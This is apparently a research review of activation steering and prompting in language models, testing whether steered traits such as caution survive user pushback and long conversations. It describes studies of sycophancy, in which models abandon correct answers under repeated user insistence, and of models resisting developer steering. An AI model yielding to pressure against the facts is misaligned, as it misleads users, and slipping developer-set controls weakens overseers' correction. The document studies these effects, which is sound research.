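If objections do work like examples, constant steering can delay a model's giving way but not prevent it, because the term N^(1−δ) grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling. If δ were 0.5, an invented value, the total pressure on Ana's adviser would be 0.8√t and the adviser would give way at the tenth objection, whereas with halving pressure it never would. The evidence from unsteered models doesn't settle which pattern is more accurate. In SPINE, Claude Sonnet 5 had collapsed on 42 of 100 false beliefs by turn 5. At a constant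 risk per turn, it would have collapsed on about 93 by turn 25, but it collapsed on 74. Later messages may have had less effect, or the remaining questions may have been those on which the model was firmest.

The equation breaks down when steering is too strong. Beyond a strength of about 3 for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two, Llama-3.1-8B's answers moved toward an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. Xu and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this:

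log-odds = (a·m + r)·D(m) + d

Here r measures the activation along the preference direction before steering, and d is a constant. D(m) is close to 1 for weak steering and falls toward 0 as steering pushes activations outside the range that later layers can handle. Xu and colleagues fitted the curve to psychopathy, power-seeking and a set of ten other concepts in two models, steering with vectors and two kinds of weight change. The curve accounted for more than 90% of the variation in 41 of 42 cases. But it has nine adjustable constants, so a close fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction at steering strengths left out of the fitting.

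Doubling the steering strength may therefore not double its effect. Suppose D is about 1 at strength 3 and 0.6 at strength 6. Doubling the strength then raises the adviser's starting log-odds from 2.5 to 3.3, instead of the 5.5 they would reach if D stayed at 1. If each objection still subtracts 0.8, the adviser holds out for only one more turn. But each objection might instead subtract less, because D multiplies everything in the bracket, including whatever the conversation has contributed to r. Xu and colleagues didn't test conversations with pushback, so we can't tell from their curve which happens.

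*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the model's own bias. The researchers used vectors or prompts to steer each of three models toward one of two opposing values, while a simulated user pressed for the other over ten turns. Without steering, the models tended to favour self-direction over security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power. In 39 of 48 combinations of model, method, value pair and direction, the favoured value came out ahead on average, whether the assistant or the user was pushing for it. The log-odds account would predict this if steering and the user's pull were about equally strong, because they would cancel out and the bias would determine the outcome. However, the researchers measured values with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates them from activations, and did not check it against human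 judgments.

### Adding an offset or lowering sensitivity

A developer who wants the adviser to hold out longer can increase the offset, s, which raises the starting point. Another option is to lower the model's sensitivity, k, so that each objection counts for less:

Lₜ = b + s − kPₜ

With the same steering, the adviser gives way at the fourth objection when k is 1 and at the seventh when k is 0.5. Low sensitivity doesn't create a value, though, because without steering the adviser would start at −0.5, already more likely to recommend the chipmaker.

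Either change can also keep the adviser from acting on good reasons. Suppose Ana's news about her $960,000 in bonds should subtract 4. The original adviser would drop from 2.5 to −1.5 and rightly change its advice. An adviser with k at 0.5 for every kind of message would end at 0.5 and keep its advice, as would one with k at 1 and an offset of 5. Ideally, k would be low for insistence and high for relevant information.

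A constant vector for caution adds an offset and doesn't directly change k, but a vector for a different behaviour might. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) built one for keeping an answer after a challenge. Lee gave Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions and then had the user doubt its answer without giving a reason. To build the vector, Lee took the model's average activations after the challenge when it went on to keep a correct answer, and subtracted the average when it went on to abandon one. Adding this vector from the challenge onward cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero. It also cut the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%, so overall accuracy did not change.

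This is direct evidence from user pushback that a vector can lower sensitivity, but the vector did so indiscriminately. It also worked well in only one model. In Qwen3-8B, it at best reduced abandoned answers from 4.8% to 3.2%, and in OLMo-2 7B it did no better than a random vector. In both Qwen models, Lee read the new answer right after the challenge, before the model could reason.

A prompt can add an offset by telling the adviser to be cautious. It can also be written to lower the sensitivity k, for instance by telling the adviser to change its recommendation only for a new fact. Lee used a system prompt to tell Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and found no measurable effect. The model abandoned 7.9% of correct answers without the prompt and 7.3% with it. But Lee tested a small model and limited its replies to 96 tokens. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an accuracy-first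 prompt on newer and larger models, and it prevented most unsupported yielding. Prompts can therefore lower sensitivity in some models, though their effect may fade as the conversation grows.

Fine-tuning can change both the offset and the sensitivity, since its effect on an activation depends on the input. Whether it changes both depends on what the training covers. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The study filled the prompt with examples of unsafe behaviour and fitted a formula that separates the model's starting tendency (here called the offset) from its response to the examples (the sensitivity). Instruction tuning lowered the offset but didn't change the sensitivity, and enough examples still brought the behaviour back.

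Arora and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small models they trained from scratch on artificial data. A little fine-tuning mainly changed the models' starting tendency. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also changed what the models had learned about each kind of text. Formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the results about equally well, so the Bayesian formula's good fit doesn't prove that models update as the theory assumes. As in the study by Bigelow and colleagues, the pressure came from examples, not from users who objected.

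Training on objections can selectively lower a model's sensitivity to them. In DuET-PD, training Llama-3.1-8B both to resist and to accept persuasion made it abandon far fewer correct answers to safety questions, but it still accepted almost as many valid corrections as before. If the training had instead increased a fixed offset toward its first answers, the model would have become less open to corrections too.

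### Is deference to users ordinary updating?

The account treats an objection as more context that shifts the odds, but people usually describe sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues compared these explanations in four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, using factual multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer and varied the source of the endorsement.

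Apparently credible sources, such as experts, textbooks and lookup tools, changed the models' answers far more often than users did. Models also adopted a source's answer more often when the prompt gave the source a higher accuracy rate. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often from the user than from a friend or stranger.

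Shapira and colleagues tested whether models defer to users to win approval. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, whereas models seeking approval should have deferred less when the user could not see the answer. In separate checks, the researchers confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information when it mattered.

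Models that yielded less to users also yielded less to credible sources. On half of the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source suggested the right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. System prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. Activation steering also lowered both rates in two smaller open models.

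Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared cause by identifying 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose the weights using only examples of deference to users and avoided those that mattered for ordinary questions. Setting the chosen weights to zero reduced sycophancy on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and left general abilities largely intact. But it also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. Sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

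On factual questions, then, deference looks largely like ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. That supports treating pushback as a term in the log-odds, even if the term is larger than it should be. Shapira and colleagues do not claim that models follow Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner would count Ana's disagreement once and give her second "I still disagree" almost no weight, but in DuET-PD, plain repetition changed most of the open models' correct answers.

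This explanation applies less clearly to values. The questions here had right answers, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the mechanism also drives social sycophancy, in which a model excessively validates a user's personal judgments or moral views. Ana's demand that the adviser approve her purchase is closer to social sycophancy.

Lee also trained a probe on questions that a model had first answered wrongly, to predict whether a challenge would make the model correct itself. The probe also helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer if replies were cut short, but not if the model had up to 1,024 tokens to respond. A single sensitivity to challenges may therefore explain both kinds of change when a model has little room to reason, but not when it can work through the challenge.

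### Resistance from inside the model

McKenzie and colleagues use the term endogenous steering resistance for cases where a steered model recovers without any objection from the user. They asked five models 38 questions that began with "explain how" and steered each answer toward an unrelated topic. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics, and added the vector at every token of the reply. A grader, Claude 4.5 Haiku, looked for replies in which the model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30.

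In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then interrupted itself with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation. The steering still showed in the second attempt, which brought in a law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 replies, and in about half of those its last attempt was better than its first, which gives the headline rate of 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 replies. Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles led to a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Recovery was most common when steering was strong enough to derail the answer but not so strong that the text became repetitive.

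A steered model that starts its answer over might be detecting the steering itself, or it might just notice that its text is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by taking off-topic openings that the steered model had written and having the same model continue them with steering off. It started over in 7% to 13.5% of replies and improved in about 95% of those. With steering on, it started over in 2% to 3% of replies and improved in about 50% of those. Off-topic text alone can therefore make the model start over, and continued steering makes it less likely to recover.

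After a restart, the model may stay on topic because it has some relevant text to build on. McKenzie and colleagues compared steered continuations in 447 cases. The continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the steering vector.

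The researchers also identified 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching these off during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity raised it to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, switching off the selected features reduced recovery by 30% to 45%. But about half of the 26 were more active when the text was on topic, so they don't simply detect irrelevant text.

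Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model started over much more often, in 31.7% of replies, but was about as likely as before to improve when it did. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction similarly produced more restarts, with no higher rate of success.

In the log-odds account, this resistance adds another negative term, which comes from the model's own reply. The resistance is probably weaker when the model is steered towards a value like caution than towards an irrelevant topic, because cautious investment advice still answers Ana's question and leaves no obvious error for the model to notice. McKenzie and colleagues left out the more abstract features because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal, and they list steering related to honesty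 as an open question.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a user's objection triggers this resistance, but it plausibly could. If off-topic text alone can make a model start over, a user who points out what is odd about a reply might make a restart more likely, as the added instruction did. The model would then appear to give way to the user while actually returning to its own bias.

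An experiment could distinguish deference to the user from resistance to the steering by having the user push in the same direction as the steering. Suppose a developer steers a risk-seeking model toward caution, and the user complains that its advice is still not cautious enough. The model should become more cautious if it defers to the user, and less cautious if the complaint triggers resistance to the steering.

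## Do steered traits last over many turns when nobody objects?

Three 2026 experiments measured drift in steered models over 10 to 30 turns without pushback. The models were steered toward occupational roles and topics, so the results apply to values such as caution only by analogy.

### How prompted characters fade

Researchers have studied drift for longer in prompted dispositions than in steered ones. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to have seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others made ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers then asked the model the same test questions after ten different lengths of each conversation,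 from none of it to all of it.

The models stayed in character less as the conversations went on, especially when the user made ordinary requests. Their answers to a personality questionnaire shifted from the character's traits toward those of the same model with no assigned character. Every conversation fit within the model's context window, so the model still had its instructions at the end.

In the log-odds account, this drift looks like an offset s that shrinks while the model's own bias b stays the same. A model can also drift away from its default character, notably with distressed users. The difference between interviews and ordinary requests also matters when choosing a neutral control. If Ana asks her cautious adviser about fund costs and bond ratings, her questions may keep bringing up risk, so the caution could last longer than if she asked for recipes.

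### Thirty turns in an occupational role

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested whether steering keeps a model in a role longer than a prompt does. The six roles included a mergers lawyer, a law professor, a cashier and an athlete. For each role, the model answered 90 questions under a system prompt describing the role and again under its default prompt. The steering vector was the average difference between the two sets of activations, using only the answers that expressed the role well enough. The researchers added this vector at every token the model generated, but not while the model processed the conversation so far.

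In single answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the role vector raised the share that were coherent and fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same as with a prompt. A random vector of the same size had no clear effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the role vector added at most 7 percentage points and fell well short of the prompt.

The researchers then ran 18 conversations of 30 turns with each method. GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how fully it expressed the role.

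| Model and method | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | −0.18 |
| Qwen, vector | 2.42 | 2.32 | −0.10 |
| Qwen, prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | −0.41 |
| Llama, prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 | −0.33 |
| Llama, vector | 2.16 | 2.03 | −0.13 |
| Llama, prompt and vector | 2.44 | 2.24 | −0.20 |

On Qwen, the role faded slightly more slowly with the vector than with the prompt, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.071). With both together, the role started strongest but faded significantly faster than with the prompt alone (p = 0.006), so by the end the vector added almost nothing. A developer who checked only the first few replies would have overestimated the vector's effect.

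These results don't show that steered and prompted roles fade equally fast. With 18 conversations per method, the 95% interval for the difference in slope on Qwen runs from −0.0013 to +0.0087 points per turn. Over 25 turns, the prompted role could lose anywhere from 0.03 points less than the steered role to 0.22 points more. The upper figure exceeds the prompted role's total loss of 0.18 points.

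There is one hint that steering lasts longer than prompting. In turns 26 to 30, the steered Qwen model's success rate was 13.3 points higher than the prompted model's, with an interval of 2.2 to 24.4 points. Answers that hit the length limit counted as failures, and the prompted model had many more of them, but excluding them raised the lead slightly, to 14.6 points. However, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose these turns after seeing their first results and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They call the lead suggestive.

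Llama's steered role also declined more slowly than its prompted role (p = 0.049), but it started lower and so had less room to decline. At the first turn, only 11.1% of steered answers succeeded, compared with 44.4% of prompted ones.

### Twenty turns on a topic

Xenos and colleagues found much larger differences, both between steering and prompting and between one steering vector and another. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, tries to remove whatever a vector has picked up besides the intended concept. It starts with the difference

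δ = μₜ − μ_G

where μₜ is the average activation for the target concept and μ_G is the average of the means for all the concepts in the dataset. The next step finds the directions in which activations for the target concept spread out more than those for other concepts. To do this, the method calculates

A = Sₜ − r S̄

where Sₜ describes the target's spread around μ_G in every direction, S̄ is the average spread of the other concepts, and r sets how heavily to penalise the spread they have. The k leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target stands out most, and the steering vector is the part of δ that lies along them. Suppose the difference for "islands" points 3 units toward islands and 1 unit toward formal language. If formality varies as much in the other concepts, the method drops the 1 and keeps the 3. When Xenos and colleagues skewed the topics in their examples,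 the filtered vector lost only 12% of its score, about a quarter of what the unfiltered one lost.

For the long conversations, they steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts, including islands, mathematical operations and negative reviews of art. They tested each method in 30 conversations with the same neutral follow-up questions, which never named the concept. A second model graded each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and a reply counted as a success if it got at least 1 on both. The table gives the percentage of replies that succeeded in the first three turns and in the last three. Contrastive activation addition is the method that Panickssery and colleagues used on Llama 2.

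| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The prompted model wrote fluently to the end but mentioned the concept less often over time. The model steered with contrastive activation addition expressed the concept as often as before, but its text broke down into repetition. Even with the best vector, fluency fell by 15 points while the concept became slightly more common. So vector steering did not wear off in these conversations. If anything, it seemed to become too strong, and Xenos and colleagues suggest that conversations longer than 20 turns may need a steering strength that decreases over time.

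The new method's final lead over the prompt, 80% to 71%, could be due to chance. Each figure comes from 90 replies in 30 conversations, and even if all of those replies were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points. Contrastive activation addition collapsed by far too much for chance to explain, but the researchers had tuned its strength for the first reply only, and at that strength a third of its early replies were already not fluent. Weaker steering might have lasted longer.

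### Ten turns, with the instruction given once or every time

*DIAL* (2026) introduces a steering method that takes written instructions. The instruction goes to a small added network, called an adapter, and never appears in the conversation. At each token, including those in the user's messages, the adapter uses the instruction and recent activations to compute a direction u of length one and a threshold τ. It then changes the activation h to

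h′ = h + max(0, τ − u·h) u

If the reading u·h is 3 and the threshold is 5, the adapter adds 2 units of u. If the reading is already 6, it adds nothing. A further step adjusts the length of the result. This is a form of threshold steering in which the direction and threshold can both change from token to token.

The adapter learns from the model's own predictions with and without the instruction in its prompt. Its training target is

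p_g ∝ p_without^(1−g) × p_with^g

where g is the desired level of adherence. At g = 1, the target is ordinary prompted behaviour. At g = 2, it is an exaggerated version, because in a choice between two words g multiplies the instruction's effect on the log-odds. If the instruction raises the probability of one word from 10% to 20%, the target at g = 2 is 36%.

To test persistence, the researchers took 100 topics that the adapter had not seen in training and, for each one, ran ten separate requests as a single conversation with Gemma-2-9B. They compared steering at g = 2 with a prompt in the first user message and with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained on the same targets. The LoRA takes its topic and level from a line at the start of the model's first reply. Scores from 0 to 2 measure how strongly replies expressed the topic. In a second set of conversations, the researchers restated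 the prompt or the line at every turn and used steering only together with the prompt.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 10, restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Steering | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Prompt and steering | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.62 |

Without any steering or instruction the score was 0.16, so by turn 10 the prompt and the LoRA had lost practically all their effect, while steering kept a good part of its effect. But the comparison favours steering, because steering acts on every token and the model gets the prompt only once. The prompt was also attached to the first request, and a model could reasonably apply it to that request alone, which would explain why the prompt's score fell by more than half in a single turn. The system prompt in Xenos and colleagues'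 experiment asked for the concept "throughout your responses", and most of the replies still included it near the end of 20 turns.

Restating the prompt removed most of the decline. At turn 10, the restated prompt scored 1.27, nearly twice as high as steering alone, and adding steering to it raised the score to 1.62. Software can easily repeat an instruction at every turn, so a steering method should have to beat a repeated prompt as well as one given only once.

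The LoRA result is weak evidence about fine-tuned dispositions. This LoRA learned to follow a line of text and lost the topic when that line was far back in the conversation, but a persona trained directly into the weights doesn't depend on such a line.

Steering also weakened, with scores 0.65 points lower in turns 2 to 10 than for the same requests asked alone. About half of the drop came between the first turn and the second. The adapter had been trained only on single replies, so its training data contained no earlier conversation. When the researchers added one to four unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples, the drop nearly disappeared. On a combined score for topic, fluency and relevance to the request, the retrained adapter stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 through all ten turns, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth. The same training did not keep the LoRA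 from weakening when its line appeared only once.

### Does steering contaminate the cache?

One reason steering might fail in long conversations is cache contamination, in which later replies draw on the stored keys and values of earlier steered replies while also being steered again themselves.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that we add αv to the activation h at token i, and that a higher layer multiplies the result by a matrix W to get the value it stores. The stored value is Whᵢ + αWv. A later token takes a weighted average of the stored values, with weights aᵢ that add up to 1, and receives

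Σ aᵢWhᵢ + αA·Wv

where A is the share of its attention that goes to steered tokens. The second term is leftover steering. (The calculation leaves out the layers in between, as well as the shifted keys, which would change the weights.)

If the user's messages are 50 tokens long, the replies are 200, and attention is spread evenly, A is 67% at the start of the second reply and 79% at the start of the twentieth. Most of the leftover steering would therefore be present by the second turn. A breakdown that develops over many turns needs feedback, in which each reply carries over part of the effect from earlier replies. If each reply adds a push of 1 to half the total from the reply before, the total levels off at 2. With 80% carried over, it levels off at 5, and with 100% it grows without limit.

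There is evidence that each step can happen. Belitsky and colleagues steer a model by editing its key-value cache just once, before it writes, which shows that stored states can influence later text. They present the single edit as more stable than steering at every token. Repetition can also sustain itself without steering. *LoopGuard* (2026) finds that when unsteered models get stuck repeating themselves in long texts, their attention locks onto the repeated passages. Some programs save memory by keeping only the parts of the cache that receive the most attention, which makes the loop harder to escape. If steering started such a loop, ordinary caching might be enough to keep it going.

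Xenos and colleagues link the failures of the other steering methods to "persistent KV caching", in which the model keeps its steered keys and values from turn to turn. But they did not test this link by running the same conversations with a clean cache. Their own method used the same kind of cache and stayed mostly fluent, so stored steering alone does not ruin a conversation.

The study of occupational roles did include a clean comparison of conversations with and without earlier steered states in the cache. In its main steered condition, the model reprocessed the earlier conversation without steering before every reply, so the cache contained the words of the steered replies but not their steered states. In a second condition, called kept history, the model reused the cache from when it wrote those replies. On Qwen, the role score fell from 2.42 to 2.32 in the main condition and from 2.39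 to 2.27 with kept history. On Llama, it fell from 2.16 to 2.03 in the main condition and from 2.18 to 1.91 with kept history. The rates of decline did not differ significantly between conditions in either model (p = 0.66 for Qwen and p = 0.33 for Llama).

This counts against cache contamination as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. The drop on Llama was about twice as large with the kept cache, and 18 conversations are too few to tell whether that difference was due to chance. The researchers had also chosen steering strengths that kept the text coherent. Contamination may matter only when steering is strong enough to disturb the text, as it was with contrastive activation addition in the 20-turn experiment.

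Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite *Prompt-Activation Duality*, a 2026 paper by Kang and colleagues, as evidence that steering the residual stream degrades over ten turns. Kang and colleagues propose intervening in the attention mechanism instead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested such a method in *Memory Inception* (2026). They convert a reminder, such as a description of a style, into keys and values that the model can attend to at a few selected layers. The reminder's influence on each new token depends on how well its keys match that token's query, whereas constant steering adds the same vector every time. The reminder stays outside the ordinary cache, but it still affects the replies, whose states are stored there.

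Liu and colleagues switched the style partway through 204 conversations of 8, 16 or 24 turns and scored how much more the later replies resembled the new style than the old one. This differs from a test of drift because the model's earlier replies pull it back toward the old style. Here too, no user objects.

| Model and conversations | Initial prompt | Contrastive activation addition | Attention-level reminder |
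|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, all | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-30B, 24 turns | 0.344 | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 turns | 0.964 | 1.380 | 1.344 |

The attention-level method had a clear advantage on Qwen and none on Llama, and its replies were rated lowest in quality on both. All three methods did worse in the longest conversations than on average. However, the quality of replies steered by contrastive activation addition barely changed with length, and on Qwen it was 8.44 over all conversations and 8.37 in those of 24 turns. Using a constant vector for 24 turns therefore does not always cause the breakdown that Xenos and colleagues observed.

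### Why the experiments disagree

The three drift experiments differ in so many ways that none of them contradicts another outright.

| | Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | Xenos and colleagues | *DIAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Occupational role | Topic | Topic |
| Steered tokens | The model's replies | Tokens during generation | All, including the user's messages |
| Choice of strength | Most in-role answers above a coherence limit | Best results on the first reply | Fixed at g = 2 |
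| Prompt | System prompt | System prompt | First user message, or every turn |
| Main score | Role expression | Topic and fluency together | Topic expression |

How long a steered trait lasts may depend on how well it fits the conversation. A model can answer almost any question in the manner of a law professor, but a model steered to talk about islands has to force them into conversations about something else, so ordinary questions give it little reason to keep the topic going. An investment adviser's caution is closer to the law professor role because it fits every question Ana asks, so it might fade slowly. None of the three experiments tested a trait that fits the conversation so closely.

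Strong steering shows up clearly in the first reply but can make later replies unreadable. A developer who tunes the strength on single replies, as Xenos and colleagues did, will not detect this problem. Weaker steering keeps the text readable but may have little effect even at the start, as with Llama in the role study.

**Steered tokens.** *DIAL*'s adapter acts on the user's messages as well as the replies, which gives it more chances to reinforce the trait. It also adjusts the size of the change at each token. *Steer Like the LLM* similarly estimates a separate steering strength for each position, by learning to imitate the changes that a prompt causes inside the model. No one has tested long conversations while varying only which tokens are steered, so we can't tell how much that choice affects how long a trait lasts.

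Whether a steered trait appears to last can depend on how the replies are scored. When replies were scored only for the concept, the success rate of contrastive activation addition barely changed over 20 turns, going from 51% to 50%. When they also had to be fluent, the number of successes fell by nearly three quarters. If an engineer tested a vector like that for resistance to pushback, most of the replies would be garbled by the end of the neutral control, leaving few fluent ones in which to measure the effect of an objection.

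## Do steered values hold when the user argues or insists?

Only one published experiment appears to have tested a steered value against a user who pushes for the opposite value over several turns. Liscio and colleagues found that steering usually failed when it opposed both the user and the model's own bias, and that steering vectors strong enough to have a clear effect often garbled the text. Other studies of steered values test them against something else, such as an instruction to play a role, or without any opposition.

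### A user who pulls toward risk

Liscio and colleagues wrote ten scenarios. Five set self-direction against security, such as a choice between spending much of one's savings on a personal project and keeping it in reserve. The other five set universalism against power. In some conversations the simulated user favoured the value they were steering the model toward, and in others the opposing one. They ran each conversation five times and tested versions of the prompt and the vector that adjust to the conversation.

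After each reply, a probe estimated how strongly the conversation expressed each value. The researchers reread the conversation with steering off for this measurement, so the steering vector could not directly raise the score. They then subtracted the security score from the self-direction score to get a single number, in standard deviations.

The case closest to Ana's adviser is an assistant steered toward security that faces a user who wants self-direction. The table shows how far the score moved between the first reply and the tenth. Positive numbers mean a move toward self-direction. The table also covers cases where the user pushed for security and where the assistant had no steering.

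| Assistant | User pushes for | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for security | Self-direction | +0.15 | +1.56 | +1.35 |
| Prompt for security | Security | −0.09 | +1.25 | +0.89 |
| Vector for security | Self-direction | +0.21 | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Vector for security | Security | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.14 |
| No steering | Self-direction | −0.70 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
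| No steering | Security | −1.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

With a prompt favoring security, both Llama models moved a long way toward self-direction when the user opposed the prompt, and nearly as far when the user supported it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose by 1.56 with an opposing user and by 1.25 with a supportive one. Most of that change had little to do with which side the user took, so it isn't evidence that the model gave way to pushback.

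The user's first message was always the same, so the gap between the two kinds of user shows how much the user's later messages mattered by the end. On Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 0.53 without steering, 0.46 with the prompt and 0.64 with the vector. Steering toward security did not make this model clearly less responsive to the user, which fits the idea that a constant vector adds an offset without lowering sensitivity. The gaps were smaller with the vector on the other two models, but the vector had wrecked those models' text. These figures are averages over five scenarios with no margin of error, so small differences could be chance. The experiment also never paired a steered assistant with a neutral user, so it cannot fully separate drift from pushback.

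A grader scored the coherence of each reply out of 100. Steering with prompts barely changed coherence. With the security vector and a user who opposed the steering, coherence fell from 83.5 without steering to 21.5 on Qwen3-14B, from 92.9 to 28.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 93.1 to 77.8 on Llama-3.1-70B. It was about as low when the user agreed with the steering, so the breakdown came from the vector rather than the user's argument. Steering toward self-direction left all three models fluent. With the other pair of values, the vector garbled Qwen's text when steering toward power and the Llama models' text when steering toward universalism.

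On Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker steering strength of 3 kept coherence at about 90 in conversations steered toward security, but had little effect on the values expressed. At a strength of 4, coherence fell below 30. The researchers tried only three strengths per model, so a strength in between might have worked better.

The probe did not detect these breakdowns. In one sample conversation, Llama-3.1-70B was steered with a vector for security, and the user was thinking of leaving a stable job for independent work. The first reply ended with the suggestion that staying might be safer for someone unwilling to accept the risk. By the third turn, after the user had described the job's safety as a trap, the reply was that leaving might be better if the user could afford the risk. In the fifth turn, the model repeated "lack of lack of" until it reached the length limit. The probe scored that reply 0.87,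 the same as the first. In the collapsed Llama-3.1-8B conversations, scores changed less from turn to turn than with any other method because the text kept repeating itself, so someone who looked only at the probe could have mistaken the collapse for stability.

Averages over a conversation can also hide an early loss. When a prompt steered Qwen3-14B toward self-direction and the user stressed security, the average score was still on the self-direction side, but the score fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama-3.1-8B's held steady. In another case, the prompt steered Llama-3.1-8B toward power and the user also favoured power, yet by turn 7 the model's score had returned to its bias toward universalism.

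The simulated users were gentler than Ana. In the sample conversations, they describe what they want and ask leading questions, such as whether autonomy usually makes up for an unsteady income, but they rarely tell the assistant it is wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested a steered value against a user who repeats an objection word for word or gets angry.

### Steered risk preferences

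The vectors that Zhu and colleagues made for risk are closer to Ana's adviser, since they change how a model chooses between gambles. The researchers built them from the choices of Gemma-2-9B. In each of 3,000 rounds, the model chose between two gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round and faced a new, randomly generated one. If π(z) is how strongly the model favours gamble z, the method assumes that the model picks a new gamble z′ over z with probability

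π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

A gamble that the model favours twice as strongly as the alternative should win two-thirds of the time. Favoured gambles survive more often over many rounds, so the record of survivors gives an estimate of π. The researchers then used regression to find the direction in activation space that best predicted π, and steered with it.

In one test, the model chose between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Steering made it more or less likely to choose the gamble, depending on the direction, but a vector made from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect. The researchers also tested their vectors on ratings of everyday risks, such as forging a signature, and on text about risk.

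None of these tests included a later turn in which a user challenged the answer, though one would be easy to add. After the model took the certain $3,000, the user could point out that the gamble pays $3,200 on average. The model could already have worked this out, and a cautious person can agree and still prefer the certain money, so a model whose caution held would keep its choice.

### When the user gives the model a new role

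Ana could also try to change the character the model plays. If she persuades it to act as a bold trader, the steering vector stays on, but its effect may change.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's preferences depend on its persona. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, from maths problems to harmful requests, and worked out a utility for each task using the approach of Mazeika and colleagues. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predicted and actual utilities had a correlation of 0.87. They call the direction the probe uses the preference vector, and it can also serve as a steering vector.

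Gilg and colleagues steered choices between two tasks by adding the vector to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other. They tested this under six personas, each set by a written prompt. Under the strongest steering, the chance of choosing a given task, averaged over the personas, was about 5% when they steered against it and about 95% when they steered toward it. The vector could make a model choose a task that went against its persona's instructions.

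On open-ended prompts, by contrast, the same vector could amplify whichever persona was active, making an evil persona's replies more evil and a contrarian's more contrarian. With the default assistant persona, the vector did not measurably change how evil the replies were.

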